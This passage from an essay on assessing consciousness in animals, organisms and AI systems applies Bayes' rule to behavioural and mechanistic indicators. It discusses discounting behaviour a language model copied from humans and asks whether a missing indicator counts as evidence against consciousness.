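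Looking for a particular mechanism behind a feature can help a great deal. Suppose a researcher does this for the common feature with the ratio of 1.5. She expects to find the mechanism in 80% of the conscious systems that have the feature, but in only 10% of the non-conscious systems that have it. Finding it multiplies the odds of consciousness by a further 8, which raises the probability from 14% to about 57%.

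Mechanisms that rarely occur in non-conscious systems are hard to find. One indicator the article recommends is resolving trade-offs between competing goals in a way that suits the context, but *E. coli* resolves a trade-off between an attractant and a repellent with one protein. The article also recommends feedback, which two neurons can provide. Knowing the mechanism keeps us from being impressed by a convincing sentence, but a loosely described mechanism produces false positives as easily as a loosely described behaviour.

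Researchers also disagree about which level of a system to examine. *From cacophony to hierarchy* distinguishes five levels for describing a system: its behaviour, its computations, the way its physical parts affect one another, how it regulates itself as an organism, and how it interacts with its environment. A program can do well on computations while having nothing at stake in its own survival, whereas a simple organism can regulate itself well without anything like a workspace. So if self-regulation is the mechanism that matters, examining how a slime mould regulates itself makes it a better candidate than its maze-solving did.

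The biochemist Nick Lane goes further and proposes an evolutionary foundation of feeling in the way cells power themselves. A cell keeps a difference in charge across its membrane as a source of power, and Lane suggests that when this difference changes, proteins throughout the membrane change with it. The cell would then sense that it is running short of energy through a physical change in its overall state, rather than through a separate sensor. The proposal is speculative, but it describes a mechanism, and it gives more reason to attribute feeling to bacteria than to programs.

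The article also concludes that no existing AI system is conscious. Its indicators support a weaker claim, that today's systems lack the mechanisms several theories link to consciousness. The article's conclusion follows only if at least one of those mechanisms is necessary for consciousness.

### Discounting what a system copied from humans

A language model will describe pain much as people do because it learned from human writing. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem, where a system can meet our criteria for sentience by imitating the beings we based those criteria on. Shiller and colleagues cite them when warning that humanlike behaviour in a language model may need a very different explanation from similar behaviour in people.

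Bayes' rule shows why a behaviour is weaker evidence of consciousness when a system may have copied it from humans. Suppose that, among systems that haven't learned from humans, 90% of conscious ones and 5% of non-conscious ones show some behaviour. Seeing it raises the probability that such a system is conscious from 10% to 67%. Now suppose that 80% of non-conscious systems that have learned from humans also show it, while the figure for conscious systems stays at 90%. For these systems, the likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 1.1, and the behaviour raises the probability only from 10% to 11%.

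This discount is principled because copying explains the behaviour whether or not the system feels anything. For the same reason, copying is not evidence that the system feels nothing. A conscious being could learn to talk about pain from others, as children do. The discount should be smaller for features that training on human writing would not produce.

The strength of the evidence also depends on what a system has copied. Someone who imitates a limp copies the outward sign of an injury without copying the injury. But an engineer who rebuilt the mechanism that produces human pain reports, in enough detail, might also have copied whatever makes those reports true. Copied output should therefore count for less as evidence of consciousness, but it is much less clear that a copied mechanism should.

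The Hero has never learned from human writing, but Muehlhauser gave it "nociceptors" and a "brain" because these features appear on lists of indicators. If someone builds a system to satisfy such a list, its success is poor evidence of anything else. The same is true of a chatbot that has learned which sentences people find convincing.

Discounting for imitation can answer the counterexamples that chatbots and programs like the Hero pose to an indicator, but not the older ones from biological systems. Slime moulds and bacteria did not learn to weigh food against harm by copying people, and Pflüger's frog did not learn to wipe away acid that way.

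### Whether a missing indicator counts against consciousness

Researchers also disagree about what the absence of indicators shows, and Branding sorts them into two camps. On the symmetry view, which he attributes to Daniel Dennett and Jonathan Birch, among others, if good experiments find too few indicators in an organism, it probably isn't conscious. On the asymmetry view, which he attributes to Jesse Prinz, Eric Schwitzgebel and Kristin Andrews, the absence of indicators isn't evidence either way.

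Branding traces the disagreement to how people choose indicators. If creatures can be conscious in different ways, indicators taken from a theory of human consciousness may miss some of them. He compares this to someone who studies only corkscrews with two levers, concludes that opening a wine bottle requires a screw, and so wrongly dismisses an opener that pumps air under the cork.

We can correct a theory of bottle openers by trying each opener on a bottle, but we can't check a theory of consciousness this way, because of the same circularity that makes indicators hard to validate. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a snail, which has at best rough counterparts of our features and could not tell us whether they were close enough for it to be conscious. Prinz accordingly treats his theory as an account of animals like us, and leaves open whether a reptile that doesn't fit it might still be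 conscious.

Andrews reaches a similar position from the everyday judgements about consciousness that we make without a theory and extend to animals by analogy. We may intuitively recognise only some of the features that go with consciousness across the living world, perhaps those most like our own.

The symmetry view is more attractive to people who choose indicators by asking what consciousness is for. If consciousness has a function, they can observe an animal failing to perform it as easily as they can observe it succeeding. Drawing conclusions about consciousness from these observations depends on having identified the function correctly and on there being no way to perform it without consciousness. Researchers who choose indicators based on a theory of consciousness can also hold the symmetry view if they deny that consciousness comes in different forms. Brian Key, for example, argues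 that fish feel no pain because they lack the neural structures responsible for pain in humans.

Bayes' rule does not allow the asymmetry view in its strictest form. If finding a feature would raise the probability of consciousness, then failing to find it must lower the probability at least slightly. In the first example, 10 conscious systems and 360 non-conscious ones lack the common feature, so a system without it has a 2.7% chance of being conscious. Of the 1,000 systems, 63% have the feature and 37% lack it, and the two results average out to the starting point:

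$$0.63 \times 14.3\% + 0.37 \times 2.7\% \approx 10\%$$

How far the probability falls depends mainly on how many conscious systems have the feature. The Digital Consciousness Model uses separate settings for how strongly a feature supports consciousness and how rare it is elsewhere. For a single feature and a starting probability of one in six (about 17%), three combinations of those settings give roughly these results.

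| Conscious systems with it | Non-conscious systems with it | Probability if present | Probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2% | 77% | 12% |
| 75% | 11% | 57% | 5% |
| 98% | 89% | 18% | 3% |

The top row is close to what the asymmetry view describes. Verbal report may be such a feature, since its presence is strong evidence of consciousness but many conscious animals probably lack it. The bottom row shows the reverse case, a feature so common that having it is almost no evidence of consciousness, though a system without it is a poor candidate. Some reaction to harm might be an example. Counterexamples like the slime mould can therefore make a feature useless as positive evidence but leave it useful for ruling systems out.

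Schwitzgebel could accept all of this and still deny that anyone can fill in the first column. We know how common a feature is among conscious humans, but not among conscious beings in general. If there may be many conscious creatures unlike us, the share of conscious beings with the feature could be 98% or 32%, so its absence could be strong or weak evidence against consciousness. The asymmetry view is then best read as a warning that we know little about that share, which is a much more serious problem when judging a slime mould than a monkey.

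A missing result is also different from a negative one. When experts withhold judgement on an indicator, Shiller and colleagues' model leaves its estimate unchanged, which seems right. Most of the gaps for the gut and the slime mould are missing results rather than negative ones.

A test for a behaviour is uninformative if the subject could not produce that behaviour. People with complete locked-in syndrome are awake and conscious but cannot move even their eyes. Their stillness is not evidence that they lack consciousness, because paralysis would produce it whether or not they were conscious. Similarly, a bacterium's failure to guard a wound is uninformative because it has no limb to guard it with. But if a fish could avoid pressing on an injury and never did, that would be some evidence that it did not feel pain from the injury.
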